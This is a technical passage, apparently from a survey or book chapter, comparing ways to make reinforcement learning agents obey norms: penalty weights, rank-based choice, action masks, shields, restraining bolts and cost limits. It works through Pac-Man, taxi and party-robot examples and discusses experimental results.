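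The search also did not always find the best weights. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler report results for an alternative set of weights for hungry and vegetarian. With it, DQN's hungry violations fell from 0.173 to 0.078 and its forbidden ghosts from 0.206 to 0.052, while the score dropped by only about 40 points. The alternative is clearly better by their scoring formula. Five agents per trial may be too few to tell good weights from lucky training runs.

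A DQN agent trained on images of the game followed the vegan norm well, with 0.001 violations per game. It did worse on the vegetarian norm, because edible ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart. Training produced no good policies for the three sets that combine the hungry norm with others. The penalty for eating a ghost comes at once, but the penalty for not eating one comes much later, so the network has trouble linking the delayed penalty to its cause.

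Both algorithms violated the vegan norm less often than two earlier methods that plan with a hand-written model of the game. Adam and Eiter's policy fixes averaged 0.19 violations per game, and OFTEN-DEEPRL, by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, averaged 0.06. All four methods violated the vegetarian norm at similar rates.

The search uses much less memory than the exact computation, but it takes a lot of time. An agent that trains for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core. At that rate, a search of 100 trials with five agents per trial takes 2,500 core-hours for a single norm set.

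### Choosing by rank without weights

An agent can follow a ranking without any weights if it never adds violations and rewards together. It keeps one Q-function for expected reward and another for expected violations. In each state, it first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations and then takes the most rewarding of these. Alcaraz gives the example of an autonomous taxi in a 50 km/h zone, with a customer at the roadside and a parking spot nearby:

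| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h, and would do so even if stopping on the road earned a reward of a million. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't matter either. Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number multiplies all expected penalties by that number, so the same actions still have the fewest violations.

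Neufeld compared this method with a weighted sum in a tiny Pac-Man game with one ghost. Both produced the same policy, with which the agent won 82% of games and ate 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 for an agent without norms. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent with a weighted sum played well and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, but the agent that chose by rank stayed at its starting position, where it could not break any norm, like the self-driving car in its garage in the thought experiment.

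Strict ranking is also sensitive to small errors. If the estimated violations for two equally safe actions differ by 0.001 because training has not finished, the agent discards one action, even if it would bring much more reward. Alcaraz therefore adds a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent also considers actions with up to 0.3 more expected violations than the safest one. In a simulated taxi test with a tolerance of 1, the taxi took a shortcut across the pavement, which counted as one violation, while a strict version did not.

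The designer also has to choose a tolerance, but it is measured in violations, so the designer doesn't need to know how much reward a violation brings. A tolerance can also select the compromise that no penalty can select. If the merchant tolerates half a violation when it chooses its route, A is ruled out, and C beats B by 7.5 to 6. *gTLO* (2022) extends this kind of ranking with thresholds to deep reinforcement learning.

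However, the tolerance applies separately to each choice, so an agent that accepts 0.3 extra violations at each of ten steps may commit three more in total. Like a δ-shield, the agent has no record of the risks it has already taken. A constrained MDP limits the total instead.

### If the task reward changes

Tasks change more often than norms. If the price of ore rises or a game gets a new scoring system, a designer would like to keep the old penalties. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler did not test whether their weights still work after such a change.

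Doubling every task reward while leaving the penalties unchanged has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the penalties. The minimal weights for the merchant's ranked norms would therefore have to double as well, from 15.5 and 57.5 to 31 and 115. These weights are just above break-even, so even a small uniform rise in rewards can make them too low. Pac-Man's vegan weight of 1,637 has a larger margin, since with doubled rewards it would act like a weight of about 819 in the original game.

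Finding the effect of changing only one reward requires an experiment. It could raise the value of a ghost from 200 points to 400, then to 1,000, and train three groups of agents at each value. One group would keep the old weights, another would get weights from a new search, and a third would choose by rank with a fixed tolerance. The experiment would test all three on the vegan norm alone and on the conflict between vegan and hungry, under both DQN and PPO. The experimenters would have to count how often the deadline never arrives, so that they don't mistake agents that stall for obedient ones.

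If the old weights produced about as few violations as the new ones, a designer could search for penalties once, add a margin and keep them when the task changes. This is more likely to work when the vegan norm is the only one, because a larger penalty then does little harm, than when norms conflict and the weights have to stay in proportion to each other and to the task. If violations rose under the old weights but not under choice by rank, every change to the task would require another search.

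## Violations while the agent is still learning

Even a penalty of the right size does not deter an agent that has never incurred it. An agent under a restraining bolt observes neither the formulas nor the penalty weights, so it can learn the penalty for a violation only by committing one.

Suppose every estimate in the waiter's Q-table starts at zero, the learning rate α is 0.5, a delivery earns 1, and the bolt subtracts 5 for each surplus drink. The waiter stands at Anna's table with a second drink for her. Handing it over and walking away both have an estimate of zero, so the waiter has no reason yet to prefer walking away. If it hands over the drink, it receives 1 − 5 = −4, and the estimate for that action falls to −2, below the estimate for walking away.

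One violation is enough here because the penalty is immediate and certain. But the table has separate entries for every state, so the waiter has to make the same mistake with Ben even after learning from its mistake with Anna. If hurrying causes a spill only one time in ten, the waiter needs ten hurried trips on average to incur its first penalty. Q-learning passes the loss back one step at a time, so when a penalty arrives several steps after the decision that caused it, as with a missed deadline, it takes several violations to affect that decision.

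### 160 violations under a perfect policy

An agent that has learned the cost of a violation will still commit one if it explores at random. A common method is to take a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Suppose ε is 0.2, the agent has five actions, one of them is forbidden, and each episode contains one such choice. The chance of a violation per episode is then 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.04, and over 4,000 episodes the expected number is

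4,000 × 0.2 × 1/5 = 160

This holds even if the learned policy is perfect from the first episode. With ten such choices per episode, the number would be 1,600.

A larger penalty doesn't help, because random choices don't depend on the estimates. The agent commits fewer violations if it explores less. If ε falls steadily from 0.2 to zero over the 4,000 episodes, the expected number of violations is about 80, and if ε is 1/k in the k-th episode, it is less than 2. But an agent that explores less may take longer to find a good policy. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. That includes the forbidden actions, so the expected number of violations has to grow without limit, however slowly.

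PPO draws its actions from learned probabilities, so a penalised action becomes rarer as training goes on, although its probability never reaches zero. Under an action mask, the agent picks its random actions only from the permitted ones, so exploration causes no violations if the mask is correct.

### Mask and bolt at the same party

Varricchione and colleagues compared the two methods on De Giacomo and colleagues' party task, in a simulated room of 5 × 5 cells. Both agents learned with n-step Sarsa (n = 100, γ = 0.999, ε = 0.2). The experiment consisted of 10 runs of 4,000 episodes, with at most 1,000 steps per episode.

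The masked agent learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner and had a higher median reward. Varricchione and colleagues state in a summary of the paper that it never broke the rule. The agent with the bolt had a median of 164.5 violations. If that is the count for a whole run, it broke the rule in roughly one episode in 24.

The figure is close to the 160 calculated above, but this may be a coincidence, because the paper does not report the number of risky choices per episode. It also does not report when the violations happened. Violations that happen because the agent has not yet learned the penalty should become rare as training continues, while those from random exploration should continue at a steady rate. A count of violations for every 100 episodes, the interval the paper uses for rewards, would show which kind was more common.

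The difference in learning speed may have little to do with the rule. The mask permits "serve" only when the robot is at a guest's table with a suitable item in hand, so it also removes pointless attempts to serve with empty hands or in an empty part of the room. The agent with the bolt had to learn that these attempts achieve nothing. The reward curves are also hard to compare because, as Varricchione and colleagues explain, the bolt adds its own rewards and the mask adds none, so the number of completed serving tasks is the fairer measure.

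### Why a mask can speed up learning

Varricchione and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the agent having fewer actions to choose from. They cite *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), which studies actions that the rules of a game make impossible. To harvest resources in the paper's strategy game, an agent must first pick a map cell that contains one of its units. Usually only two cells qualify, so a random pick succeeds 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map but only 0.3% of the time on a 24 × 24 map.

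PPO agents with invalid actions masked reached the target score of 40 on every map after 9% to 18% of the training time. Other agents had no mask and received a penalty for each invalid action. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 also scored 40, but those with a penalty of 1 scored zero because they learned to avoid invalid actions but never learned to harvest. On the larger maps, none of the penalties produced an average score above 1. A large penalty meant to make the trained agent obedient may therefore stop it from exploring before it has learned its task.

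Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify a mechanism that may explain such failures. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states. When an action fails in the states the agent has visited, training lowers its probability there, and also in similar states that the agent has not reached yet, including those where the action would be right. For a simplified policy with n actions, they prove that after T updates the probability of the action in such an unvisited state is at most

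e^(−K) / n

where K is a sum of T positive terms, one for each update. The terms are larger if the network represents the unvisited state much like the visited ones.

In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, "descend" works only on a staircase. In an experiment without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing it on a staircase fell from about 2.3% to less than 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for over 100 million. With a mask, the probability stayed at roughly 50% or more. An agent working as a waiter that at first meets only minors, and is penalized for each glass of wine it serves them, could similarly become unlikely to offer wine to the first adult it meets.

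The mask helped mostly by speeding up learning. One type of network reached a score of 1 after 63% of training with a mask and 84% without. Its final scores in Craftax were close, at 45.6 with the mask and 43.9 without.

Shields can have a similar effect on actions that are possible but unsafe. In a small grid world in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The shielded agent learned to reach it quickly because it did not have to learn by trial and error how to avoid the opponent. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) uses filters that correct an unsafe control signal as little as possible. Using the filter during training eliminated violations in that study, and the agents learned from less data and performed better with the filter on afterwards.

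### When a mask slows learning down

A mask can also block the easiest way to the first reward. Suppose an untrained robot starts in a corridor with a wall behind it and moves forward or back with equal probability. It needs n² steps on average to reach a guest n steps away. That is 36 steps if the direct route is 6 steps long, but 144 if the mask forces the robot onto a 12-step detour, so doubling the distance quadruples the average time to the first reward. The detour may be necessary, but a mask that forbids more than the rule requires can cause this delay unnecessarily.

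Errors are a particular risk when a mask is learned from data. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that an inaccurate shield can discard the best safe actions, so the agent never tries them. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that excessive caution does most harm in situations that lead to high rewards, so its method trains the safety filter more often on those situations before the agent starts learning its task.

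### Training in a simulator

De Giacomo and colleagues avoid real violations during training by using a simulator. This is a good solution for the party task, where the 164.5 violations harmed nobody because the guests were simulated. But it works only if the simulator is accurate about the rule and the robot stops exploring once it is deployed.

Suppose the simulator models the robot's movements perfectly but gets the bolt's fluents wrong, because it always seats the minors on the left. The robot can then learn to serve wine to everyone on the right, and it will do the same at a real party where minors sit there. Its deliveries will go smoothly, so its task performance won't reveal the mistake. Facts about people, such as who sits where and who swaps seats, may also be harder to simulate than a robot's movements.

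*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) reports that a learned policy was safe in all test runs in its training environment. In a modified environment, the policy still performed its task well, but its probability of staying safe fell to almost zero. With a shield, the same policy stayed safe in both environments, although it earned less reward in the training environment than it did without the shield.

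If the robot kept exploring with ε = 0.2 after deployment, by the earlier calculation it would commit 160 violations over the next 4,000 real evenings. De Giacomo and colleagues' published scores come from runs without exploration, so they describe a robot that has stopped exploring. Such a robot can't learn from experience when the bar adds a new drink, so someone has to update the simulator and retrain the robot.

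Researchers should therefore report violations during training separately from violations by the finished policy. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) does this for agents with shields learned from data. It counts violations throughout 30,000 training episodes, and after every 1,000 episodes it tests the current policy with exploration switched off. The training count matters when a robot learns among real guests, and the test results matter when it learns in a simulator.

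### What constrained methods promise during training

A Lagrangian method can exceed its limit during training, as the merchant did in its first nine rounds. Constrained policy optimisation, which De Giacomo and colleagues contrast with their own method, is stricter. It changes the policy in small steps, each chosen to keep the estimated expected cost within the limit.

Even if all its estimates are correct, such a method limits only the average number of violations. With a limit of 0.25 surplus drinks per evening, the waiter may serve 1,000 surplus drinks over 4,000 evenings, far more than the 160 that random exploration caused above. A designer who wants fewer violations during training has to set a lower limit from the start.

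*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) compares constrained policy optimisation with a shield that uses a learned model to simulate the next few steps. The shielded agents committed far fewer violations during training, but the other agents trained for two to five times as long and so had more opportunities to break the rule. The shield also needs data before its model is useful. In one environment, it was off until episode 20, on in every other episode until episode 30, and always on after that.

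### Exploring an unknown world

A method needs some prior knowledge to prevent violations from the first step. Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons, one for lemonade and one for wine, and its first guest is a minor. The robot has no evidence about which button is which, so no algorithm can guarantee that it will press the right one.

The method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) starts from a region known to be safe and a set of possible dynamics, meaning candidate descriptions of how the system responds to control. It then repeats three steps:

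1. It looks for behaviour that is safe under every candidate that the data have not yet ruled out.
2. Within that behaviour, it steers the system to where the remaining candidates disagree by more than a set amount, and takes measurements.
3. It discards the candidates that contradict the measurements, which can enlarge the safe region but never shrinks it.

Under four assumptions, the system stays safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the designer chooses, and exploration ends within a bounded time. To find the first safe region, the designer can look for an area around a resting point to which the system returns under all sampled candidates. The theorem is not stated for temporal rules. A designer could add the state of a rule's automaton to the system's state, but would then have to show that the proof still works when part of the state changes in jumps.

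*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) does address temporal rules. It uses Signal Temporal Logic, which describes how measured quantities change over time, such as "the water level stays below 100 litres for the next ten minutes". The paper proposes a learning method that enforces such rules throughout training, and contrasts this with earlier work in which extra rewards led only the final policy to satisfy them. The learner has no model of the world's dynamics, but the part of the system that enforces the rules must know something about what the actions do, as the example with the two buttons shows.

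The methods differ mainly in what this knowledge has to include:

| Method | What someone must know about the world before training | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt | nothing about the effects of actions | no limit |
| Action mask | which actions break the rule, and when | none if the mask is correct |
| Classical shield | everything that can happen, but no probabilities | none while the world fits the model |
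| Adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues | which transitions are possible | risk usually kept under a limit |
| *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* | a safe region and a set of possible dynamics | none, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Shield with a learned model | nothing, but it needs data first | no protection at first |
| Shield learned from mistakes | nothing | at least one before the shield can help |

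### Taking the mask off

A mask prevents forbidden actions without teaching the agent to avoid them. The agent never tries a forbidden action, so the entry for that action in its Q-table keeps its starting value. If that value is zero and deliveries earn positive rewards, the other entries become positive, and the robot may continue to ignore the untried action after the mask is removed. If instead every step earns a reward of -1 and the episode ends when all guests have been served, the other entries become negative. The untried action then has the highest value, so once the mask is removed, the robot gives Anna a second drink as soon as it can.

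Either way, the robot will probably stop obeying if it keeps learning. The task still gives a reward of 1 for a surplus drink, and without the mask, the robot will eventually discover this through random exploration. If someone switches off all of the mask's software, the robot also loses its record of who has been served.

Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from their trained agents, with these results:

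| Map | Score with mask | Score after removal | Invalid choices of unit per episode after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

They conclude that the agents still behave usefully to some extent. That is fair judging by the score, and on the larger maps these agents did much better than those trained with penalties. But an episode has at most 200 steps, so most of their actions on the two largest maps were invalid, which would have been disastrous if those actions had violated a norm.

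Zabounidis and colleagues found that the score in Craftax collapsed from 45.6 to −0.9. They attribute this to the fact that a network with a mask never has to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it isn't, and measurements of the network's internal activity support this explanation. The size of the drop is less certain, because their results table lists these scores under "predicted" masks, although the agents had not been trained to predict masks.

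One remedy is to train the network, alongside its policy, to predict which actions the mask would permit. After training, these predictions replace the mask. Agents with this extra training scored 48.8 with the real mask and 43.2 with the predicted one. The method needs correct labels during training, and it no longer guarantees obedience because the predicted mask can be wrong.

In both studies, the forbidden actions were mostly useless. But breaking a norm often brings more reward, so a network that has learned that deliveries earn rewards might well choose a second delivery to Anna once it can. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests a case closer to this one. Its agents play a version of the game Snake against another snake, with rewards that encourage them to win by cutting it off. After 270,000 training episodes, the researchers ran each policy for 1,000 games without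 a shield. The agent trained without a shield did better than every agent trained with one, including those that received −100 for each action the shield blocked. With the shield on, all the agents performed about equally well.

A designer can instead remove the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) finds that when a shield is suddenly switched off, the agent has come to rely on it too much. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent sometimes carries out a forbidden action and receives the penalty. If the agent attempts a violation in 4% of episodes, and the probability of applying the shield falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes, about 20 attempts succeed.

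Combining penalties with a mask that stays on is safer. Neufeld tested this in the tiny Pac-Man game, using a supervisor that blocks forbidden actions. Under the supervisor, an ordinary Q-learning agent ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6%. Agents that had also learned from penalties for violations ate no ghosts under the supervisor and had the highest win rates in the experiment.

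## What the experiments have tested

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the original restraining bolt in four simulated worlds: the video game Breakout, the children's robot game Sapientino, the cocktail party and a simplified Minecraft. The agents learned to do what the bolt rewarded in all four. But most of the rules gave the agent a task, such as visiting colours in a set order, and few forbade anything that would have earned it more reward. The tests are therefore better evidence that a bolt can teach an agent a task than that it can stop the agent from earning reward in a forbidden way.

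### Four small worlds

| World and agent | What the agent perceived | What the bolt perceived | Training time | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, moves and fires | paddle; ball's position and direction | which bricks remain | 5 minutes | plotted, no figure given |
| Breakout, only moves | the same | the same | 1 hour | plotted, no figure given |
| Sapientino, steps in four directions | position and heading | beeps; colour of the current cell | 3 minutes | 14 of 14 visits |
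| Sapientino, has to turn | the same | the same | 1 hour | 21 of 21 visits |
| Party | own position; places of items and guests | guests' identity, age and items received | 3 minutes | 4 of 4 deliveries |
| Minecraft, steps in four directions | position and heading | gathering and tool use | 5 minutes | 10 of 10 tasks |
| Minecraft, has to turn | the same | the same | 15 minutes | 10 of 10 tasks |

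In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each agent earned a reward for every brick it hit, and the bolt required it to finish the columns from left to right. It could knock bricks out of later columns early, as long as it left at least one standing in each. One agent could fire straight up and only had to stand under the correct column, while the other had to steer the ball. The second agent got twelve times as much training, but this doesn't measure how much harder steering is, because the experimenters set the time limits and gave the first agent a wall of 24 bricks and the second a wall of 20. Both the task and the rule ended with an empty wall, so obeying the rule did little more than slow the agents down.

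In the real Sapientino, children program a small robot to drive across a grid of 5 × 7 cells and beep on cells that match. The simulated version had seven colours with three cells each. One rule required the robot to visit at least two cells of each colour, in a fixed order of colours, and the other required it to visit all three. The robot could not perceive colours, but each colour stayed in the same cells, so it could learn which cells to visit from their positions. Without the bolt, it could have learned only how to move around the grid.

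The 2019 paper uses two robots and two rules but shows results for only two of the four combinations. These pair the easier movements with the easier rule and the harder movements with the harder rule, so the results can't separate the effect of the robot's movements from that of the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues state only that other configurations gave similar results.

The formula printed for the two-cell rule is weaker than the rule in words. For at least one of the three cells of a colour, call it j, the formula requires

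□(visit j → ○(¬beep U visit another cell of that colour))

The printed formula requires that after the robot visits cell j, its next beep must be on another cell of the same colour. If the robot visits only one of a colour's three cells, the condition is trivially true for the other two, so one visit per colour is enough to satisfy the formula. The robot scored 14, two visits for each of seven colours, so the software probably used a stricter rule than the printed one. An agent trained on the printed formula would have had a reason to stop at one visit per colour, because one visit takes less time than two.

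The party experiment has the clearest conflict between reward and rule. Without the bolt, the robot learns to bring one item to any person by the shortest path. With the bolt, it has to obey the full party rule while serving two guests. After about one minute of simulation, it settled on a policy that did so. The guests sat in known places, so the robot could use their locations to learn who should get what.

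The Minecraft variant is a small grid world, not the commercial game. Each of its ten tasks requires the agent to gather resources and use tools in sequence. In their 2020 summary, De Giacomo and colleagues also describe a bolt against forbidden actions, such as trying to use a tool where there is none. The published score counts completed tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agents violated this prohibition.

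### How the set-up favoured obedience

An episode ended as soon as the agent satisfied the rule, broke it irreversibly, or used up its maximum number of actions. In the party experiment, the episode ended once both guests had a drink and a snack. The robot therefore never had time to earn more reward from another delivery after serving both guests, which is when the incentive to serve a second drink is greatest.

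Ending the episode at a breach also works as a punishment, because the agent loses everything it could still have earned. In the earlier example, a robot has served Anna, has time for four more deliveries worth 1 each, and will get a bolt reward of 3 at the end of the evening if it serves her nothing more. If the evening continues after a breach, as a real party would, the robot earns 4 by breaking the rule, which is more than the bolt reward. If the evening stops at the first extra drink, the robot earns only 1, so the same bolt reward is enough to make it obey.

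The agents also received extra rewards for progress, which De Giacomo and colleagues describe in their 2018 paper. Each automaton state q gets a number Φ(q), its potential, which is higher the closer q is to an accepting state. A move from q to q′ then adds

γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

to the agent's reward. Suppose the potential in Sapientino is the number of correct visits so far, and γ is 0.999, as in the tests. The fifth correct visit adds 0.999 × 5 − 4 = 0.995, and every later step without progress costs 0.005. The software can assign the potentials automatically from the automaton. It can even do so while it is still building the automaton, which avoids constructing a very large one in full, but the published results use automata built in advance.

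According to a theorem in the 2018 paper, these extra rewards don't change which policies are optimal. Over an episode of T steps, their discounted sum is γᵀΦ(q_T) − Φ(q₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. The starting state q₀ is always the same, so only the final state q_T can affect which policy is optimal. The theorem therefore holds only if the final potential counts as zero however the episode ends. The construction gives accepting states the highest potential, and the test episodes ended in those states. Unless the software reset the potential to zero at the end, the agents received a bonus for compliance on top of the bolt's stated reward.

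De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that training always produced a policy consistent with the rule. The tests therefore can't show how often training fails. They also didn't include an agent trained without the bolt state or without the extra rewards, so they can't show how much either contributed.

The scores come from runs without exploration and measure progress on the rule. At the party, a breach ended the episode, so a score of 4 means the robot obeyed throughout that run. A lower score could mean that it broke the rule or ran out of time. Later experiments with Pac-Man and with action masks measured violation rates over many episodes, which these scores do not.

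### Simulated robots

The 2019 paper describes learning in a simulator and then executing in the real world, but all its published results come from simulators. Sapientino exists as a physical toy, and the party task follows a scenario from RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. The group ran the party task in Stage, a robot simulator, with navigation software from the robotics framework ROS. In the 2018 paper, De Giacomo and colleagues list designing actual robots in real environments as future work.

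The simulator supplied the facts that would be hardest to obtain at a real party: who each guest was, how old they were and what they had received. The results show that the robot could learn the rule when the bolt had this information, but the experiment did not test whether a camera could provide it.

### A bolt learned from another agent

All these tests started from a hand-written formula, but in their 2020 paper on imitation, De Giacomo and colleagues start from recordings of an expert agent. The expert labels each episode as good or bad, and a program searches for an automaton that accepts all the good episodes and none of the bad ones. The designer then attaches a reward to the accepting states, which turns the automaton into a bolt for a second agent.

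The traces record events, such as "the first column is gone", rather than the expert's actions, so the second agent can bring about the same events in its own way.

To find the automaton, the group used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It asks a teacher two kinds of question: whether a given trace is good, and whether a proposed automaton is the right one. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must name a trace that it misjudges. With a teacher who knows the right automaton, L* is guaranteed to find it. Here nobody plays that part, so the software answers from the recordings:

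- It calls a trace bad if the recordings label it bad, and good otherwise.
- It approves an automaton that sorts all the recorded traces correctly. Otherwise, it returns a trace that the automaton gets wrong.

The first answer permits everything that the recordings do not label as bad, which is risky for prohibitions. If the recordings come from parties where no minor ever received wine, no bad trace contains that event. The learned automaton may then accept it, and the robot can collect its full reward after serving wine to a sixteen-year-old. To teach the alcohol clause, somebody has to record or invent a violation. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice may accept any trace that the recordings do not forbid, and mention random answers as an alternative. Treating every unrecorded trace as bad would cause the opposite problem, because the robot could lose its reward for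 serving the guests in an order that the expert never used.

The group tested the method on three pairs of agents. The details are in WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, an online description of the experiments by the research project that partly funded them:

| World | Expert | Learner | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | fires at the bricks; perceives only the paddle | steers the ball; perceives the paddle and the ball | clear three columns from left to right |
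| Sapientino | steps in four directions | turns and drives | visit red, green and blue in that order, with no wrong beep |
| Minecraft | jumps straight to any resource or tool | turns and drives | get iron, get wood, then use the factory |

These rules are very simple. If we ignore steps where nothing relevant happens, each rule has exactly one good trace, which consists of three events. Five automaton states are enough for such a rule: one each for zero, one, two and three completed events, and a dead end for everything else. The party rule for two guests needs at least 17 states.

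The experimenters also knew each rule beforehand. They wrote a formula, played the expert's easier version of the game, and used the formula to label the traces. After training, they ran the learner's policy alongside the original formula's automaton and checked whether the automaton reached an accepting state. The tests show that the method can recover a short rule from correctly labelled examples, which is easier than recovering one from a human expert's examples when some are mislabelled.

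De Giacomo and colleagues report that the learned automaton was consistent with the task in all three worlds and that every learner mastered its task. They add on their conference poster that the recorded traces were complete enough for the learners to find an optimal policy. WhiteMech provides recordings of these policies and notes that the learned automaton typically differs from the formula's but is close enough. None of these reports includes figures. The paper omits the learners' results on the grounds that they resemble those of 2019. It also does not state how many traces the method needed, so it gives a designer little basis for judging how many a longer rule would require.

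### Bolt, mask and cost limit at one party

Varricchione and colleagues compared a mask with a restraining bolt on the party task, while Quint and colleagues tested automaton costs on other tasks. Testing all three methods on the party task could show how much each depends on guests staying in known places.

Suppose one guest comes each evening and is a minor half the time. The robot brings one drink and earns 2 for wine and 1 for lemonade. In the first version of the test, minors and adults have separate tables, so the robot can tell them apart by where they sit. In the second, guests sit anywhere, and the robot can't perceive their age. The best policies would then have these averages per evening:

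| Method | Separate tables: task reward | Separate tables: violations | Any table: task reward | Any table: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask that detects age | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bolt with a penalty of 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bolt with a penalty of 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Cost limit of 0.1 violations | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The two penalties look equally good when minors have their own table. Wine for a minor is then worth at most 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than lemonade. When guests sit anywhere, the smaller penalty applies only half the time, so wine is worth 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 on average and the robot serves it to everyone. A designer who tested this penalty only with separate tables would see no violations, and then get one every second evening with free seating. The larger penalty prevents these violations, but the robot then serves lemonade to adults too.

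The mask does best because its sensor detects the guest's age before the robot acts, and the list of permitted actions passes that information to the robot. Running each method with and without the guest's age as an input to the robot would show how much of the mask's advantage comes from this. If the bolts did as well as the mask when the robot knew the age, the missing information would explain the difference. If the bolts still produced violations, the cause would have to be the penalty or the training.

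The experiment should also remove the help that the 2019 agents had, by continuing each evening after a breach and after every guest has been served, and by still rewarding surplus deliveries. All three methods should use the same fluents and the same extra rewards for progress, if there are any. The experimenters should repeat the training often enough to see how much the results vary.

A final version could add errors to the age sensor. If the camera mistook one minor in twenty for an adult, the mask would permit wine for 5% of minors, and the robot would break the rule on 2.5% of evenings. The same errors would affect the cost limit, since the software would miss one violation in twenty and allow slightly more than 0.1 violations per evening. The experimenters would therefore need to count violations using each guest's true age instead of the camera's estimate.
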